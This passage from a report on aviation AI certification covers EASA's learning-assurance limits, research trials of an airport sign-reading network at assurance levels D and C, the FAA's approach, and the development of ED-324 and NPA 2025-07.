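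### Can anyone show that the data are good enough?

The bounds are of little use unless the data resemble real operations. EASA's terms for this are completeness (the data cover the whole ODD) and representativeness (they follow the right distribution). It hoped to get methods for showing both from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year EU-funded research project. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and delivered their final report in May 2024.

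In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tested existing methods on tables, images and speech. None could isolate even some of those factors. The results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, and the speech tests gave nothing helpful. The team still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, and dismissed few of them. Since Numalis sells a tool for checking neural networks and Airbus has an interest in certifying them, the consortium had little reason to exaggerate the problem's difficulty.

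To measure objectively whether a data set is complete, the team has to know the full range of what can happen and how often, which is what it was supposed to learn from the data. The two properties also conflict, because a network needs many examples of a rare condition, such as snow on a sign, to learn it properly, but adding them makes the data less like normal operations. If the team also adds extra snow examples to the test set, it can no longer apply the Hoeffding calculation directly. It has to weight the results by how often snow really occurs, so it needs to know that frequency.

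Belkacem and colleagues also tested generalisation bounds on aviation examples. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to support confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. This fits the earlier comparison between a small network with two inputs and the sign reader. In one of the project's examples, a collision-avoidance system for drones, a network has to reproduce existing lookup tables, so the right answers are available in advance, which is impossible for every possible picture of an airport.

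### The limits EASA set

EASA does not expect applicants to meet every learning-assurance objective in full. Where they fall short, it allows an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup when the network's output looks wrong. The extra layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

At first, EASA also would not accept IDAL A or B for any item in an AI/ML constituent that uses supervised learning. It cited limited operational experience and the lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Of the sign-reading cameras described earlier, this limit would allow the one that reads signs aloud (level D) and the one that brakes the aircraft (level C), but not the one that steers an aircraft with no pilot.

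The guidelines for aircraft systems sometimes let engineers give an item a lower assurance level than its function if something independent backs it up. EASA ruled out such reductions inside an AI/ML constituent, so engineers can't avoid the cap by adding a second system. EASA said it would revisit the limits once it had more experience.

EASA accepts unsupervised learning only at level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to obtain. Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning. Applicants must also confirm that their system cannot keep learning in service, since EASA will not accept such learning "at this stage".

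## Certification trials and the move to formal rules, 2021 to 2026

While EASA was writing its guidance, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center studied how far the existing standards could be applied without it. They used the airport sign reader as their example and began with the level D version, which only reads signs aloud.

### A level D network on paper

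Dmitriev and colleagues treated a trained network as low-level requirements by moving training out of the software process and up to system level. The software team receives a finished network and writes code from it, much as programmers can already work from an engineer's design model under DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. The written requirements for the network become the high-level requirements, which people can read, review and test against.

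Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the network could meet DO-178C. Dmitriev and colleagues reached the same conclusion for ARP4754A and the related hardware standard. Their reading of the standards is sound, but the same reasoning would admit any unreadable component that passes its tests, so we learn more from it about level D than about neural networks.

Dmitriev and colleagues then built a sign reader to test the idea. The system is hypothetical and belongs to no aircraft project. It had to recognise signs up to 75 metres away with a precision of at least 95%, figures the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. YOLO v2, a compact and widely used detection network, draws a box around each sign and classifies it as mandatory or informational, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the lettering.

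The researchers found no public collection of airport signs, so they wrote a script that took pictures at four airports in the flight simulator FlightGear. They kept 500 pictures and set aside 150 of them for testing, then added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network's average precision on the combined test set was above 99%.

With a target of only 95%, 200 pictures could in principle be enough, because a network that makes no mistakes on 200 independent pictures has a true error rate below about 3.4%, with 99.9% confidence. But the test pictures had influenced training. When early versions did worse on them than on the validation pictures, the researchers studied the failures, corrected the data and trained again. They also used the real frames for further training after testing on them. The 99% therefore partly reflects failures they had already seen and fixed.

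Their compliance table has 11 development and verification objectives. They left out three (software architecture, loading the program into the aircraft computer and compatibility with that computer) because they thought using a network did not affect these objectives, and they ran their tests on a PC. They counted two more as implicitly met because the system and the software shared one set of requirements. Five depend on writing requirements, peer review and testing.

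The last of the 11 is about derived requirements. The project had no aircraft to take requirements from, so all of its requirements were derived, and there was no formal safety assessment to send them to. The missing assessment is a larger omission than it looks, because DO-178C relies on the safety process to supply requirements worth meeting.

### Two networks for level C

At level C, DO-178C's objectives cover the low-level requirements, so a team that has treated a network's weights as low-level requirements must account for them. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) proposed using the system's architecture to avoid this. They and two co-authors then built a prototype of the sign reader that can brake the aircraft, and described it in *Runway Sign Classifier*.

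The prototype runs two networks in parallel. The first is the YOLO v2 detector from the earlier study, written in MATLAB and trained on pictures from the FlightGear simulator. The second is Faster R-CNN, a deeper, two-stage network that a different person developed in Python and trained on pictures from another simulator, X-Plane. A safety monitor written in ordinary code compares their results. If the networks agree on the class of sign and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that, with this design, each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

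They analysed 23 objectives that come in above level D:

| Treatment | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Mostly reviews of requirements and test cases, and tests of the networks in place of reviews of low-level requirements |
| Met on the model, not on the aircraft program | 4 | Compliance and robustness of the program against low-level requirements; correctness of test procedures and results |
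| Justified by the second network and the monitor | 4 | Derived low-level requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage |
| Left to conventional methods | 1 | How parts of the program exchange data and control one another |

Dmitriev and colleagues count five objectives in the third group, but their detailed analysis ties only four to the architecture. EASA had located the problem in those four in 2020. A second network doesn't meet any of these objectives, and Dmitriev and colleagues offer it as a reason to do without them.

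The strength of this reason depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. If each misreads 1% of signs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one sign in 10,000. If a tenth of one network's errors coincide with errors by the other, that rises to one in 1,000. The study reports how closely the boxes agree, but not how often both networks were wrong about the same picture. Faster R-CNN scored 100% average precision on its own test set, which leaves hardly any mistakes to compare. The different simulators, languages and developers should make shared errors less likely, but both networks learned from simulated scenes and would use the same camera, so a dirty lens would affect both.

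Agreement is also weak evidence when there are few possible answers. The original requirements distinguish only mandatory signs from information signs, so two networks that both misclassify a sign must agree.

The monitor's threshold is also questionable. The researchers required the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, to be at least 0.32. They chose this value to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to keep undetected errors below a set limit. They derived it from a curve fitted to the overlaps on the FlightGear test pictures, with a reported mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. A quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

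For a system that brakes the aircraft, a missing output can be dangerous. The monitor withholds the output when the two networks disagree, and it has nothing to compare if neither network detects a holding-position sign. Later camera frames may allow the system to recover in some of these cases, but an applicant for certification would have to show how many. This study, like the one at level D, was a demonstration and did not lead to approval.

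### EASA's rule against level reduction

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". This design depends on lowering each network from level C to level D, so it conflicts with that rule if both networks belong to one constituent.

EASA's limits allow level C, so the conflict is over evidence. An applicant could still fit two networks and a monitor, and EASA would have no reason to object to the extra protection, but each network would need the evidence for level C. This matters in practice because the assurance level determines which of EASA's objectives an applicant must satisfy, which of those need independent checking, and which are optional.

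EASA's wording, which concerns items within constituents, seems to leave room for an applicant to put each network in its own constituent and divide the function between them at system level, so that both start at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more strictly. They say a learned component gets no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", which would also rule out this split. The strict reading makes more sense of the rule, since moving the boundary does not make the networks' errors more independent.

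EASA doesn't ask for traceable weights either. Dmitriev and colleagues compared their objectives with EASA's 2023 draft and found no counterpart for the four they had justified by architecture. Neither the researchers nor EASA still expects a network to meet those four objectives. The researchers would use a second network instead, while EASA asks for learning assurance.

### The American route

The closest thing to official acceptance came from the United States. Collins Aerospace developed Recommended Cruise Level, a level D function that suggests altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper for the function, a document in which the regulator and an applicant settle how to deal with something new. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its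 data and its training, and supplied test results.

The issue paper records agreement on a method of compliance, which comes before product approval. Cofer, one of the three authors who report the agreement, works for Collins. The case is also fairly easy because the older algorithm can supply the right answer for any number of test inputs, while no such reference exists for a camera image of a wet taxiway.

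Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's approach "bottom-up". The FAA starts with individual applications under existing rules and adds new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short, whereas EASA wrote general objectives first. The FAA also wants to judge the finished model. It has asked industry to think in terms of measurable properties, such as the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in input and how much of the input range the data cover. EASA asks for similar measurements but also sets many more objectives for how the team develops the model.

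*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research done between 2021 and 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which is closer to EASA's position than to the FAA's. It also examines run-time assurance, which checks a system's behaviour while it operates, like the monitors EASA allows.

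### A standard for the learned part

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that declared the existing standards inadequate in 2021 has been writing an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. The issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It accepts only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and nothing above level C, so an applicant cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee could not agree on guidance for those levels. The committee also left human factors and information security out of the first issue, and plans a second that will include reinforcement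 learning.

The new standard, ED-324, fits between the existing ones. Under ARP4754B/ED-79B, engineers develop the system and decide what the machine-learning constituent has to do. ED-324 then covers the constituent's requirements, the data, and the design and verification of the model. The team implements the result under DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware, neither of which changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare ED-324 with DO-297, which has a similar role for computers that several aircraft functions share.

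The team has to show that the implemented model still performs like the trained one, a check that doesn't fit easily into the old standards. If the model is spread over several pieces of software or hardware, the team has to test them together, because testing each piece separately can't show this.

The draft has moved slowly. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August, with a deadline in mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

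ED-324 missed that date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (June 2026) describes the standard as still in development, with a new target of December 2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites the 2025 consultation draft. Neither body appears to have published the standard by 5 December 2026.

Neither the FAA nor EASA has promised to adopt the draft standard. The FAA is concerned that it focuses more on the development process than on the resulting model. EASA wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on a wide range of real projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also worried that the text would be ready too late for the agency's own rulemaking.

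### NPA 2025-07

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including data quality, human oversight and robustness. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so these requirements apply to aircraft through aviation rules. EASA presents its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, as its response to the Act. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the notice's full title, which refers to "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness with acceptable means of compliance and guidance.

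EASA explained the proposal in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. It said the framework builds on existing principles, including development assurance, and must expand the guidelines for traditional systems to address the challenges of AI. This matches the Concept Paper. EASA also kept its initial limit on criticality and its ban on learning in service. Model updates have to come from training done elsewhere and go through a controlled change process.

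The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI must meet "the same standards as any other system in civil aviation", and that black boxes nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks above level D, because those standards require traceability from requirements to code. If the association means the same level of safety, EASA shares that aim and disagrees only about the evidence needed to show it.

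The first proposal is deliberately general. EASA told Halldale that a second NPA will connect it to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the task list many of those regulations, from aircrew licensing to aerodromes, and the related certification specifications and means of compliance. How learning assurance will fit with AMC 20-115D in an applicant's legal obligations is therefore mainly a matter for the second proposal.

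The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and closed in February 2026. The group that helped EASA draft the text included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, so the text had American input early. EASA planned the second NPA for 2026. In June it released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "Level 3" systems that can operate with no human present.

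When EASA (2026) described its work to Asia-Pacific regulators that September, it still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention a second one. It also stated its original argument more mildly than in 2020, writing that a learned system's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications individually, through special conditions and similar project documents based on the Concept Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper reports none and describes AI that assists aircrew as "already being explored".
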